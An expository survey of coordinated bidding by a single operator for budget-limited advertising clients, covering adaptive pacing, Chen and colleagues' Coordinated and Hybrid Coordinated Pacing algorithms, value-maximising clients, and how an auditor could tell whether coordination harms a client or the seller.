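# Coordinated bidding by one operator for budget-limited clients, and how to detect collusion among AI agents

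## Repeated auctions, budgets and what clients earn when agents bid independently

Coordinated bidding is the joint choice of bids for several parties in the same auctions. The bidders may arrange it among themselves, as in a traditional bidding ring, or it may result from their all using one operator, such as an advertising agency or a company that runs AI agents for its customers. Coordination becomes collusion when the parties ought to be competing and it harms the other side of the market. Whether a particular case is illegal is a separate question. Much of the theory about a single operator comes from online advertising, where software places nearly all the bids in billions of auctions.

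Suppose an agency bids for two competing shoe shops, A and B. Each time somebody opens a news page, the site auctions one advertising slot, and the highest bidder wins it and pays the second-highest bid. In one auction, the slot is worth 8 cents to A and 6 cents to B, and the highest bid from anyone else, the outside bid, is 2 cents. If each shop's agent bids what the slot is worth to that shop, A wins and pays 6 cents. If the agency held back B's bid, A would pay only 2 cents, and B would be no worse off because it loses either way. The 4 cents A saves would come out of the seller's revenue.

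The effect of coordination on each client is harder to work out over thousands of auctions. Both shops have budgets, and the money A saves today lets A bid more tomorrow, perhaps in auctions that B would have won. To tell whether the agency can leave both clients better off, we need to know each client's baseline, which is what it would have earned from independent bidding. In independent bidding, each client's agent uses that client's own information and ignores the other client.

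### Automated bidding services

Few advertisers set their own bids auction by auction. Gaitonde, Li and colleagues (2022) report in *Budget Pacing in Repeated Auctions* that all major advertising platforms offer automated budget management and that mature platforms have adopted bidding agents almost universally. The client states a budget and the most it would pay for each kind of opportunity, and the agent turns these into bids. In another common arrangement, the client submits a budget and a target return on its spending. *Mechanism Design via Market Clearing-Prices for Value Maximizers* (2026) starts from this arrangement.

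The agent need not belong to the platform. Simmons (2019), in *Where the Bidding Never Stops*, describes an industry of outside firms that run the bidding for clients. A platform has detailed statistics on the entire market, while an agency usually has information on all of its own clients, which makes coordination possible, as Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Coordinated Dynamic Bidding in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Budgets*. A large retailer with many campaigns is in a similar position, and Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Coordination of Value-Maximizing Bidders*, use a single model for a retailer's campaigns and an agency's clients.

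### The second-price rule without a budget

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the highest rival bid, so a client's own bid affects only whether it wins. Consider a client that values a slot at 8 cents. If the highest rival bid is 6 cents, lowering its bid from 8 to 7 saves nothing, and lowering it to 5 forfeits a profit of 2 cents. If the highest rival bid is 9 cents, a bid of 8 loses the auction, and a bid of 10 wins the slot at a loss of 1 cent. Whatever the rivals bid, no bid earns the client more than a bid of 8. Auction theorists call the rule truthful because a client can bid its true value without having to predict its rivals' bids.

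The argument assumes that the client cares about profit (value minus payment) and that winning this auction doesn't affect the next one. The second assumption fails when the client has a limited budget, because money spent in this auction can't be spent in the next.

### What a budget changes

Suppose a client values each of four slots at 10 cents, has a total budget of 10 cents, and faces highest rival bids of 9, 4, 8 and 5 cents. If it bids its full value, it wins the first slot for 9 cents, has 1 cent left and loses the other three, for a profit of 1 cent. If it bids about 6.7 cents every time, it wins the second and fourth slots for a total of 9 cents and makes a profit of 11 cents. The first slot is profitable on its own, but buying it uses money that would earn more on later slots.

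The general rule in a second-price auction is to bid v/(1+λ), where v is the slot's value to the client and λ is the profit that each cent of budget could earn elsewhere. Winning a slot at price d costs d and forgoes λd in profit elsewhere, so the slot is worth having only if v is at least (1+λ)d, or equivalently if d is at most v/(1+λ). A client that bids v/(1+λ) wins exactly the slots that meet this condition. The bid of 6.7 cents corresponds to λ = 0.5.

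Scaling down all bids by a common factor in this way is called pacing, and λ is the pacing multiplier. For a profit-seeking client in a truthful auction, no more elaborate bidding rule does better than the right single multiplier. This is fortunate, because an advertiser may enter millions of auctions a day and has no time to reason about each. (Some authors give the name pacing multiplier to the fraction 1/(1+λ) itself, so that a λ of 0.25 appears in their work as 0.8.)

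### Adaptive pacing, step by step

The right λ depends on prices that the agent has not yet seen. Balseiro and Gur (2019), in *Learning in Repeated Auctions with Budgets*, proposed that the agent should find it by watching its own spending. The client's budget B over T auctions gives a target spending rate ρ = B/T. The agent then repeats four steps, which Chen and colleagues set out as follows:

1. Observe the value v of the current slot.
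2. Bid v/(1+λ), or whatever is left of the budget if that is less.
3. Note the payment z, which is zero after a loss.
4. Replace λ with λ − ε(ρ − z), where ε is a small step size, typically 1/√T.

A payment above the target rate raises λ and lowers the next bids, and a payment below it does the reverse. The agent keeps λ between zero and a fixed ceiling, so it never bids above value.

For example, a client with $12 for 400 auctions has ρ = 3 cents and ε = 0.05. Its values never exceed 10 cents, and its agent starts with λ = 0. The calculations use cents.

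| Round | Value | λ before | Bid | Highest rival bid | Payment | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.00 | 8.00 | 6 | 6 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.15 | 7.83 | 7 | 7 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.35 | 5.93 | 6 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.20 | 5.00 | 2 | 2 | 0.15 |

Round 3 offers the same value and the same rival bid as round 1, but the client loses because two expensive wins have raised its multiplier. In round 4, the client wins and its multiplier still falls, because it paid less than its target rate. The method therefore doesn't always follow the common simplification, which Simmons uses, of bidding less after a win and more after a loss.

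As long as the multiplier λ does not reach either of its two limits, it equals ε times the difference between the client's total spending and its target to date. After four rounds, the client has spent 15 cents against a target of 12, so λ is 0.05 × 3 = 0.15. Because λ has a ceiling, so does the overspending, and Gaitonde and colleagues give a bound on how early the money can run out. With the numbers above and a ceiling of 10/3, this is at most about 25 auctions before the end of the 400.

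An agent using adaptive pacing needs to know only its own values, wins and payments. Balseiro and Gur showed that when competing bids come from the same distribution in every auction, the agent's average result approaches the best anyone could have achieved with full hindsight. No bidding rule can guarantee this if the competition can change arbitrarily. Halfway through a campaign, an agent cannot tell whether to spend now or save for cheaper slots that may never come. *Optimally Pacing Budget Spending and Learning* (2026) cites this dilemma as the reason agents cannot match even the best fixed multiplier in hindsight. Adaptive pacing still secures the largest share of the hindsight result that any rule can guarantee.

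### The benchmark: everyone paces independently

When several clients pace at once, each one's payments depend on the others' multipliers. Chen and colleagues define the baseline for their study of coordination as the point where these adjustments come to rest. Write G_k(λ) for the amount client k spends per auction, on average, when the clients use the list of multipliers λ. The resting point λ* satisfies two conditions for every client:

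- average spending is within the target rate, G_k(λ*) ≤ ρ_k;
- either the client spends exactly its target rate, or its multiplier is zero and it bids its full value.

A client that is short of money thus spends its whole budget at an even rate, while a client with money to spare has no reason to shade its bids. The benchmark is the profit each client earns at λ*. The operator has a practical reason to beat this benchmark for every client, since a client that would earn more by bidding independently should leave.

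Suppose the two shoe shops have independent values spread evenly between 0 and 10 cents, the outside bid is zero, and each shop has a target rate of 1 cent per auction. By symmetry they use the same multiplier, so the shop with the higher value wins and pays the other's paced bid. With λ = 0, each would spend 1.67 cents per auction on average, which is above the target. The multiplier therefore settles at λ* = 0.67, which lowers average spending to 1 cent. Each shop then wins slots worth 3.33 cents per auction on average, for a profit of 2.33 cents.

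If both budgets grow until they no longer bind, the multipliers fall to zero, the same shop wins each auction as before, and profit drops to 1.67 cents. The larger budgets only let the shops push up each other's prices. Tight budgets soften competition between an operator's clients even without coordination, so coordination can add at most 1 cent per client per auction when budgets are tight, compared with 1.67 cents when they don't bind. An auditor who assumed that independent, budget-limited agents bid their full value would overestimate the gain from coordination.

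Chen and colleagues need a condition on spending, strong monotonicity, to guarantee that the multipliers reach λ*. For some positive constant γ and any two lists of multipliers λ and λ′, it requires

(λ − λ′) · (G(λ′) − G(λ)) ≥ γ‖λ − λ′‖².

With one client, this condition means that spending falls by at least a fixed rate as the multiplier rises. With several, it means roughly that each client's multiplier affects that client's own spending more than it affects the others' spending. Near the resting point of the two shoe shops, for example, a small rise in A's multiplier cuts A's spending by twice as much as it raises B's. The condition must hold over the whole range of multipliers, which is much harder to check. When it does, λ* exists and is unique, and the average distance between the multipliers and λ* shrinks to zero as the number of auctions grows.

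How often real markets meet the condition is unknown, and Chen and colleagues list relaxing it first among their open problems. Their experiments are mildly encouraging. They ran the algorithms on bidding records from iPinYou, a Chinese advertising company, and on synthetic data, without verifying the condition in each case, and the averages of the multipliers still settled close to their theoretical values. The model also draws the outside bid from a fixed distribution, as though the other bidders never reacted to anything, and this simplification matters more for a real audit.

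Balseiro and Gur also showed that, in a large market where everyone paces, a single client gains almost nothing by switching to another strategy, even with complete information. Fikioris, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) stress in *Robust Temporal Guarantees in Budgeted Sequential Auctions* that this result applies to small bidders in large markets. It also assumes that only one bidder changes strategy while the others continue as before. An operator that changes two clients' bids together breaks the second condition, and also the first if the clients are big enough, so stability against single deviations does not protect against coordination.

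### When the multipliers do not settle

Much less is certain without the monotonicity condition. *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies* (Filos-Ratsikas, Kokkalis and Latifian, 2026) reviews the results on computation. Second-price auctions always have at least one pacing equilibrium, but finding even an approximate one is PPAD-complete, and no efficient general method is known for problems in that class. There is therefore little reason to expect agents doing simple arithmetic on their own payments to reach an equilibrium reliably. Efficient methods do exist when either the number of bidders or the number of goods is fixed. *Pacing Equilibria in Second-Price Auctions with Few Goods* (2026) notes that assuming a fixed number of bidders is often unsuitable, since advertising markets typically have thousands of them.

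Gaitonde and colleagues proved a lower bound on liquid welfare that holds even if the agents never converge. Liquid welfare is the total value clients win, with each client's value capped at its budget, so a client with a $12 budget that wins slots worth $20 counts for $12. If all agents use gradient-based pacing of the kind described above, expected liquid welfare is at least half of the best achievable, apart from an error that becomes negligible over many auctions. This holds for both first-price and second-price auctions. The bound applies only to the total, not to each client's share, so it cannot replace λ* for judging whether client B in particular lost out.

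Their evidence on individual clients is partly experimental. They simulated competing pacing agents with auction and campaign data from Microsoft's Bing. Each agent's shortfall against the best fixed multiplier grew more slowly than T^(3/5), where T is the number of auctions, so the average loss per auction shrank over time. Budget pacing seems to work fairly well on realistic data, even if it can do worse in the worst case.

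Agents with a return-on-spend target instead of a budget can be far less stable. *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems* (Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues, 2024) shows that such agents may cycle indefinitely or end up in one of two different stable states. *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) proves that they can also be chaotic, meaning that a tiny difference in starting point grows exponentially until the outcome cannot be predicted. This can happen with only two bidders and two items if the adjustment steps are large enough. Neither paper includes budgets, so neither shows that budget pacing is chaotic. Still, if the multipliers in a simulation of independent bidding do not level off, one run from one starting point is poor evidence of what a client would have earned, and the baseline should be a range.

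### Clients that want profit and clients that want value

So far every client has been a profit maximiser, which seeks the largest total of value minus payment, within its budget if it has one. The technical papers call this a "utility maximiser". A value maximiser seeks the most value it can win without spending more than that value in total. Guan and colleagues write this goal as maximising the sum of v, the client's value, over the auctions won, subject to the sum of v minus payment being at least zero. A client may demand more than one dollar of value per dollar spent. Dividing its values by that target ratio gives the same constraint as in the standard case.

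Profit maximisers and value maximisers bid differently. Suppose a client with ample money can buy three slots, each worth 10 cents to it, at prices of 4, 9 and 12 cents. A profit maximiser buys the first two and makes 7 cents. A value maximiser buys all three, because it pays 25 cents for slots worth 30, and its gain on the first slot covers its loss on the last. To win the last slot, it must bid more than 12 cents for something worth 10. Bidding above value is normal for a value maximiser but would be a mistake for a profit maximiser in a second-price auction, so anyone reading bid records has to know which goal the client gave its agent before calling a bid irrational.

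Anagnostides and colleagues offer several reasons why advertisers choose value goals. Firms often fix an advertising budget and then try to get as much exposure as they can for it. They can check afterwards how many clicks or views they received, but to check profit they would need a money value for each click, which they rarely have. Gaitonde and colleagues also use the term value maximisation, but they forbid the agent to bid above value in any single auction. With that cap, a budget and a second-price auction, the same pacing rule is best for maximising either value or profit, so the bids no longer differ.

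### Auction formats in current use

Most of the results above concern the second-price auction, which is no longer the usual format everywhere. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, writing in September 2026, describe first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid, as dominant in display advertising exchanges, and Fikioris, Kleinberg and colleagues call them the predominant format in online advertising overall. However, *Auto-Bidding with Disentangled Advertiser Profiles and Train-Free Adaptation* (2026), from the same month, still calls the second-price mechanism widely adopted. For sponsored listings in online shops, *Complexity of Autobidding Equilibria in GSP Sponsored Shopping* (2026) analyses the generalised second-price auction, which sells several ranked positions at once and, in its basic form, charges each winner the next-highest bid. An auditor should therefore check which format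 a marketplace uses before applying any of the theory.

Platforms still use pacing after the change of auction format. In *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions*, Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos (2026) observe that multipliers are optimal only in truthful auctions, yet remain the standard choice on very large platforms that use other rules. The change affects equilibrium theory more. If budgets alone determine the multipliers, first-price auctions are the easier case, because an equilibrium always exists, is essentially unique and can be computed quickly. If each profit maximiser instead chooses its multiplier strategically, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues show that there may be no stable outcome, even with two bidders and two items, and therefore no single baseline like λ*.

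The agency's simplest saving is also harder to achieve under a first-price rule. In the opening example, withdrawing client B's bid cut client A's price from 6 cents to 2 without changing A's bid. In a first-price auction, A would still pay whatever it bid, so the agency would also have to lower A's bid to just above an outside bid that it cannot see in advance. If it guessed too low, both clients would lose the slot.

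## Coordinating clients that want profit

Suppose a slot is worth 10 cents to client A and 8 cents to client B, and the outside bid is 5 cents. If both clients bid their values, A pays 8 cents and makes a 2-cent profit. If the operator bids zero for B, A pays 5 cents and makes a 5-cent profit.

Bidders at traditional auctions have long done the same in groups called rings. Graham and Marshall (1987), in *Collusive Bidder Behavior at Single-Object Second-Price and English Auctions*, drew on interviews with ring members and with auctioneers who tried to defeat the rings. One retired auctioneer said that in 40 years he had never attended an auction without a ring. Their theory covers a single auction, and Chen and colleagues build on it by adding budgets and thousands of rounds.

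### A ring in a single auction

In Graham and Marshall's model, each bidder knows only its own value, and all the values come independently from the same distribution. The ring has its highest-value member bid that member's full value and the others bid zero. This saves money only when the ring contains the two bidders with the highest values overall. If the slot had been worth 4 cents to B, A would have paid the outside bid of 5 cents whether or not B bid.

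A ring has to find out which member has the highest value, and it has to give B a reason to stand aside. Graham and Marshall propose a procedure that does both:

1. An organiser from outside the auction pays every member the same fixed sum.
2. Each member reports its value to the organiser, who sends the member with the highest report to the auction.
3. If that member wins, it pays the seller the auction price. If the second-highest report in the ring is above that price, it also pays the organiser the difference.

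In the example, A pays 5 cents to the seller and 3 cents to the organiser. If the organiser collected 3 cents in every auction, it could pay A and B 1.5 cents each and break even. A's profit would be 3.5 cents instead of 2, and B's would be 1.5 cents instead of zero. Neither can gain by lying about its value, because A's payments still add up to the second-highest value, 8 cents, as in an ordinary second-price auction, and the 1.5 cents does not depend on what either client reports.

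An advertising operator already knows its clients' values, so clients don't need to report them. But Chen and colleagues rule out payments between clients, so the operator can reward client B only with slots. When budgets are limited, the choice of who bids in each round can leave a client worse off than if it had bid alone.

### The same clients over 100 auctions

Suppose the auction above takes place 100 times and each client has a budget of 400 cents. For simplicity, the agents don't pace their spending, so each bids its full value until its money runs out. If they bid independently, A wins the first 50 slots at 8 cents each, which uses up its budget. B then wins the other 50 at 5 cents each.

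The operator could instead send the higher-value client to every auction until its budget runs out. Or it could let each client win the same slots it would have won independently, and only remove the other client's bid.

| Arrangement | Slots won by A | Slots won by B | A's profit | B's profit | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bidding | 50 at 8 cents | 50 at 5 cents | 100 | 150 | 650 |
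| Higher-value client always bids | 80 at 5 cents | 20 at 5 cents | 400 | 60 | 500 |
| Independent wins kept | 50 at 5 cents | 50 at 5 cents | 250 | 150 | 500 |

B loses 90 cents when the operator always sends the higher-value client, even though B still pays 5 cents for every slot it wins. B loses because A, which used to run out of money halfway through, now pays less and stays in the market for another 30 auctions. A client can therefore lose from coordination without paying a higher price, and an auditor who looked only at prices would miss the loss.

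Letting each client keep the wins it would have had bidding independently protects B, but B gains nothing, because A's bids never set B's price. A finishes with 150 cents unspent. The seller loses 150 cents in revenue either way.

### Why one positive bid is enough

Chen and colleagues show with a short argument (Lemma 3.1) that for any coordinated strategy that respects the clients' budgets, another strategy makes at most one positive bid per round and leaves no client with a lower expected profit. This narrows the operator's search for a strategy.

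The construction keeps the highest of the bids that the original strategy would place and sets the rest to zero. The same client wins in the same rounds as before, but it now pays only the outside bid instead of the higher of the outside bid and the next bid in the coalition. No client spends more, so every budget still holds. The operator can keep simulating the original strategy because it knows all the bids it would have placed and, after a win, the outside bid.

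Chen and colleagues call such a strategy a "bid rotation", although the clients need not take turns. The operator still has to choose the representative, the one client allowed to make a positive bid, and decide how much that client should bid.

Choosing one client before the real auction is close to ordinary practice in online advertising. *Real-Time Bidding Benchmarking with iPinYou Dataset* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2014) describes how a demand-side platform, the software through which advertisers buy slots, answers a bid request by first holding an internal auction among all its eligible campaigns and then sending a bid to the exchange. A record with only one bid per platform could therefore reflect how the software works rather than an attempt to suppress competition.

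### Coordinated Pacing

The simplest way to choose the representative is to pick the client that would have bid the most. Chen and colleagues call their version of this rule Coordinated Pacing. Each client has its own pacing multiplier ξ. In every round, the operator does the following:

1. It calculates each client's paced bid, v/(1+ξ), up to the client's remaining budget.
2. It makes the client with the highest paced bid the representative, submits that bid, and bids zero for everyone else.
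3. It updates each client's ξ from that client's own payment, as in adaptive pacing.

A client that is not the representative pays nothing, so its multiplier falls and its later bids rise.

Chen and colleagues proved that if all clients have the same budget and the same distribution of values, each earns strictly more per auction in the long run than at λ*, the point where independently paced bidding settles. The proof again requires the strong monotonicity condition, this time for the amounts clients spend under Coordinated Pacing.

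To see where the gain comes from, take the two shoe shops again, with the same values and a target rate of 1 cent per auction, but let the outside bid be spread evenly between 0 and 10 cents instead of being zero. The multipliers then settle as follows:

| Average per auction | Independent bidding | Coordinated Pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier of each shop | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Share of slots won by the two shops together | 52% | 60% |
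| Value won by each shop | 1.94 cents | 2.24 cents |
| Payment by each shop | 1.00 cent | 1.00 cent |
| Profit of each shop | 0.94 cents | 1.24 cents |

Removing the other shop's bid makes each slot cheaper. The shops would underspend with their old multipliers, so the multipliers fall and the bids rise. The shops then win more often against outsiders, and profit goes up by about a third.

The seller still collects 2 cents per auction from the shops, but the shops win more slots for that money and outsiders win fewer. If the budgets were too large to bind, the multipliers would be zero with or without coordination, and coordinating would let the shops win the same slots for less money. An audit that compared only the coalition's total spending before and after coordination would detect the second case but miss the first.

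### Where Coordinated Pacing fails

Clients with different budgets or values have no such guarantee. Chen and colleagues give an example with two clients, A and B, where A has the higher value and the outside bid is zero. When the clients bid independently, A must pay B's bid to win. If A's budget is small, A must scale down its bids, and B sometimes wins. Under Coordinated Pacing, the representative pays nothing, so A's multiplier drops to zero. A then becomes the representative every time, and B never wins.

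In a simple example, a slot is always worth 10 cents to A, its value to B is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 cents, and each client has a target rate of 3.33 cents. When they bid independently, A settles on a bid of about 8.16 cents and makes a profit of 4.83 cents per auction. B wins when its value is above A's bid, and makes 0.17 cents per auction. Under Coordinated Pacing, A makes the full 10 cents and B makes nothing.

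Chen and colleagues simulated a slightly less extreme version, in which A's value occasionally falls into B's range. Over 1,000 runs of 20,000 rounds each, B earned less on average than under independent bidding. The loss comes from the rule for choosing the representative. Multipliers that fail to settle aren't the cause, because Chen and colleagues had also checked numerically that the monotonicity condition held.

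The two clients' average profit would not show that B is worse off. In the calculation above, total profit doubles from 5 cents per auction to 10, while B loses all of its profit. An operator that reports results only for the whole coalition leaves out each client's profit, which B would need to know.

### Hybrid Coordinated Pacing

Chen and colleagues' remedy, Hybrid Coordinated Pacing, separates the choice of representative from the bid in the real auction. Each client has an internal multiplier λ, which determines who becomes the representative, and an external multiplier μ, which determines how much the representative bids.

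Each round has four steps:

1. The operator calculates an internal bid v/(1+λ) for every client and makes the client with the highest one the representative.
2. The representative bids v/(1+μ) in the real auction, and everyone else bids zero. Neither bid may exceed the client's remaining budget.
3. The operator works out what each client would have paid if all the internal bids had gone into the real auction, and updates λ with that hypothetical payment.
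4. It updates μ with the actual payment, and lowers μ to the new λ if it would otherwise be higher.

The internal multipliers thus behave as if the clients were still bidding independently, and they settle at the same λ*. Each client keeps at least the chances to win it would have had on its own. The external multiplier then lets the client spend what it saves from lower prices.

Suppose A's value is 8 cents and B's is 6. A has an internal multiplier of 0.25 and an external multiplier of 0.10, while B's internal multiplier is 0.20. Their internal bids are 6.40 and 5.00 cents, so A becomes the representative and bids 7.27 cents. With a target rate of 3 cents and a step size of 0.05, the result depends on the outside bid:

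| | Outside bid of 3 cents | Outside bid of 7 cents |
|---|---|---|
| A's actual payment | 3 | 7 |
| A's hypothetical payment | 5 | 0 |
| A's internal multiplier afterwards | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| A's external multiplier afterwards | 0.10 | 0.10 |

When the outside bid is 3 cents, A would have paid B's 5 cents under independent bidding, so the internal multiplier rises even though A paid just its target rate. When the outside bid is 7 cents, A wins a slot that its internal bid would have lost. The 7-cent payment would raise the external multiplier to 0.30, but the external multiplier cannot exceed the internal one, which has just fallen to 0.10.

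This cap exists because the operator sees the outside bid only when its representative wins. If μ is at most λ, the real bid is at least as high as the internal bid. So whenever the internal bid would have won, the real bid wins too, and the operator learns the price it needs for step 3. If the real bid loses, the internal bid would also have lost, so the hypothetical payment is zero.

The cap can also keep a client's bids too high for a while after an expensive win, as in the last column. Chen and colleagues show that when the steps are small, this happens too rarely for the client to run out of budget much before the end.

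In the case where Coordinated Pacing left B with nothing, the hybrid algorithm lets A win about 82% of the slots and B about 18%, the same shares as under independent bidding, and both pay zero. A's profit rises from 4.83 to 8.16 cents per auction and B's from 0.17 to 1.67.

The algorithm also makes auditing easier, because to run it the operator must continuously estimate how each client would have bid and paid independently. A client that suspects it has lost out could ask for the log of internal multipliers and hypothetical payments, which would show its baseline directly.

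### Why at most one client gains nothing

Chen and colleagues proved in Theorem 4.1 that Hybrid Coordinated Pacing gives every client at least its benchmark profit in the long run, and that at most one client fails to gain. This holds for any mix of client budgets and value distributions. The theorem requires spending to be strongly monotone under independent bidding. It also requires that raising a client's external multiplier always lowers its expected spending at no less than some minimum rate.

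The proof compares the two resting points in two steps. The first step holds the external multipliers at λ*. Each client then wins exactly the slots it would have won independently, but pays only the outside bid rather than the higher of the outside bid and the best bid from another client, so its profit cannot fall. The second step lowers the external multiplier to its own resting point μ*, which is never above λ*. The client then wins some further slots, none at a loss, because it still never bids more than its value.

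A client gains from the first step if another client's bid would sometimes have set the price it pays. Chen and colleagues show that this is true of every client except possibly the one whose highest paced bid is the lowest in the coalition. Each of the others sometimes outbids that client when that client's bid is above the outside bid, and saves money in those rounds.

They also give an example in which one client, B, really does gain nothing. Neither client has a binding budget, so both bid their values. B's value is between 0 and 2, A's is either between 0 and 1 or between 4 and 5, and the outside bid is between 1 and 5. B can win only when A's value is in the lower range, and the outside bid is then at least as high as A's bid. Removing A's bid therefore never lowers B's price.

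A gains in this example, but very little. If all values within the stated ranges are equally likely, A saves about 0.01 per auction on a profit of about 0.76. The theorem guarantees a gain but sets no minimum size for it, so an agency could advertise a proven benefit for nearly all of its clients while delivering almost nothing to most of them.

The guarantee also gets stronger as a campaign gets longer. With the recommended step size, the bound on the possible shortfall shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/4), where T is the number of auctions, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many auctions. Independent pacing converges at the same rate in the same analysis, so coordination is no slower, but a short campaign can end below the benchmark even if nothing has gone wrong.

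Protecting each client is harder than raising the clients' combined total. For clients that want value instead of profit, Guan and colleagues say it is still an open problem to find a mechanism that benefits every client when the clients are not identical.

### Total profit and side payments

For clients with the same budget and value distribution, Chen and colleagues compare both algorithms with a planner who knows every value and outside bid in advance and divides the slots to maximise the clients' combined profit within each client's budget. In the long run, both algorithms match the planner's average profit per auction, so no other coordinated algorithm could make one of these clients better off without making another worse off.

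The proof works because identical clients end up with identical multipliers. The rule behind the planner's upper bound gives the slot to the client with the largest v − (1+μ)d, if that is positive, where v is the client's value, μ is its multiplier and d is the outside bid. Coordinated Pacing chooses the client with the largest v/(1+ξ), where ξ is the client's multiplier in that algorithm. If all the multipliers are equal, both rules pick the client with the highest value.

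The two rules can disagree when multipliers are unequal. Suppose a slot is worth 8 cents to A, whose multiplier is 1, and 5 cents to B, whose multiplier is 0.1, and the outside bid is 1 cent. The planner favors A, with a score of 6 to B's 3.9, but B has the higher paced bid, at about 4.5 cents to A's 4. The result therefore doesn't carry over to a coalition of unequal clients, and Chen and colleagues leave that case open.

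Protecting B can lower total profit when the clients are unequal. In the illustration with 100 auctions, the clients made 400 cents in total when each kept its independent wins, and 460 when the operator always sent the higher-value client. If A could pay B, both could be better off under the second arrangement. A would have to pay at least 90 cents to make up for B's loss, and could pay up to 150 without falling below the 250 cents it makes when B is protected.

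In *The Power of Media Agencies in Ad Auctions*, Romano, Castiglioni and colleagues (2022) study agencies that do use money to keep clients from leaving, in two auction formats for selling several ad slots at once. They also analyse a version they consider more realistic, in which clients may pay the agency but the agency may not pay them, so it could not give B its 90 cents.

Chen and colleagues exclude payments in both directions. They argue that advertisers enter auctions to get their products seen, not to make financial investments. This describes many advertisers reasonably well, but it fits poorly with a model in which clients maximise value minus payment. An advertiser that mainly wants exposure is closer to a value maximiser, and a profit guarantee may not be the one it cares about.

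### Tests on iPinYou data

Chen and colleagues tested both algorithms on data from a bidding competition that iPinYou held in 2013. They used 2,521,630 records from five advertisers. According to Zhang and colleagues, the records date from 13 to 15 June, and the advertisers were two online retailers, a software company, an oil company and a tyre company.

Chen and colleagues simulated new auctions from logged bids instead of replaying the original ones. They scaled the bids to lie between 0 and 1 and split each advertiser's records at random to create coalitions of 5 or 15 clients. In each of 20,000 rounds, they drew every client's value from that client's records and the outside bid from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 0.2.

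The budgets were artificial too. The average target rate ranged from 0.01 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and individual clients' rates varied around that average. The simulation ran 20 times for each setting.

Both algorithms raised the coalition's total profit well above that of independent bidding, and the improvement grew with the budgets. Under independent bidding, total profit fell towards zero as budgets increased. The two shoe shops experienced a weaker version of this effect when their budgets stopped binding.

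Coordinated Pacing produced slightly more total profit than the hybrid algorithm, but its gains varied more between clients, and it could not ensure that every client gained. In simulations with five clients that had different value distributions, every client gained under the hybrid algorithm, while the vast majority gained under Coordinated Pacing. With identical clients, the two algorithms gave the same results, as the theory predicts.

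In the iPinYou experiment, the gain per client was smaller with 15 clients than with 5. The extra clients had to share the same 20,000 slots, and the outside competition stayed the same. Graham and Marshall found that each member's expected payoff rises with the size of the ring if the seller's minimum price stays the same, but they made a different comparison. In their model, a larger ring recruits bidders who would otherwise have competed against it.

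It is doubtful that the real data add much. *Real-time Bidding Strategy in Display Advertising* (2022) and *Bid Optimization using Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2021) both report that iPinYou's agent bid a fixed price of 300, in the dataset's units, for every impression in this period. A constant bid cannot show that one impression was worth more to an advertiser than another. Chen and colleagues say they used fields for the bid or winning price and for the price paid, but they do not discuss the fixed bid. If the variation in their values came from the prices paid, it reflected what rivals were willing to bid.

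The records also leave out every auction that iPinYou lost. According to Zhang and colleagues, iPinYou had won between 18% and 46% of the auctions it entered for these five advertisers in the preceding week. The experiment is good evidence that the algorithms work on irregular distributions outside the textbook cases. An auditor cannot use it to estimate how much real advertisers would gain, because neither the advertisers' values nor their competitors' bids were real.

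### What the guarantees assume

Besides the ban on side payments, the theory depends on the operator knowing each client's value for every slot before it bids. An agency may have only an estimate, such as the predicted chance of a click multiplied by what the client says a click is worth. If the estimates for B are too low, B will become the representative too rarely, and B's internal multiplier will track a baseline that is also too low. B would then lose slots even though the algorithm appeared to protect it.

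The operator must also be allowed to use what it knows about one client when it sets another's bid. Zhang and colleagues point out that advertisers may refuse to let a platform use their data to help other advertisers. An operator that honours such a restriction could not compare its clients' values, so neither algorithm would work.

The calculations assume that clients' values are independent of each other and across rounds. Two shoe shops' values would probably be correlated, since a visitor who has just searched for running shoes is valuable to both. The price saving does not depend on independence, and it would probably be larger in such a market because the shops would more often set each other's prices. The proofs do not cover whether the multipliers would still settle where the theory predicts.

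Chen and colleagues justify the fixed distribution of outside bids as an approximation for markets with many outside bidders, each too small to matter much. The assumption also means that the seller never raises its minimum price, although Graham and Marshall found that a seller facing a ring should raise it, and by more for larger rings.

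## Coordinating clients that want volume

An online shoe shop may ask its agent for as many sales as possible, provided that every $1 of advertising brings in at least $5 of sales. Google's *About Target ROAS bidding* uses a similar shop to explain one of Google's standard settings. The shop enters a target return of 500%, and the software adjusts each bid to maximize sales value while keeping the average return near the target. Some sales may cost more than the target allows if others cost less.

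This is the value maximiser's constraint from earlier, known as a return-on-spend limit. Once value is divided by the target, the shop's surplus (total value minus total payment) must not fall below zero. The shop values surplus only because it can be used to win more slots.

In a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Guan and colleagues studied what happens when one operator coordinates several such clients. Their clients have a return-on-spend limit but no budget. Chen and colleagues studied profit maximisers with a budget but no return target, so neither set of results extends the other.

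### Why these clients bid above value

Let θ be the extra value that one more cent of surplus would let a client win elsewhere. Winning a slot worth v at price d adds v to the client's value and v − d to its surplus, so the slot is worth having if v + θ(v − d) ≥ 0, or equivalently if d ≤ v(1 + 1/θ). In a second-price auction, the client wins exactly these slots by bidding v(1 + 1/θ), which is more than v. With θ = 4, it bids 12.5 cents for a slot worth 10 cents.

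A budget can reverse this. Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues (2024), in *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*, give the best bid for a client that has both kinds of limit. After the values have been divided by the target, it is

v(1 + θ)/(θ + β),

where β is the extra value that one more cent of budget would buy. The bid exceeds v only if β is below 1. A client whose budget is so tight that another cent would buy 2 cents of value should bid less than value. Guan and colleagues' first theorem assumes that every client bids at least its value, so it doesn't cover this client. Such clients exist: Google's target-return campaigns can run into their budgets, and Google announced changes to its bidding for budget-limited campaigns from August 2026.

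### Choosing the representative by value

In Guan and colleagues' scheme, the client with the highest value becomes the representative. It bids the amount its own algorithm computes, and the other clients bid zero. Coordinated Pacing compares the clients' paced bids rather than their values.

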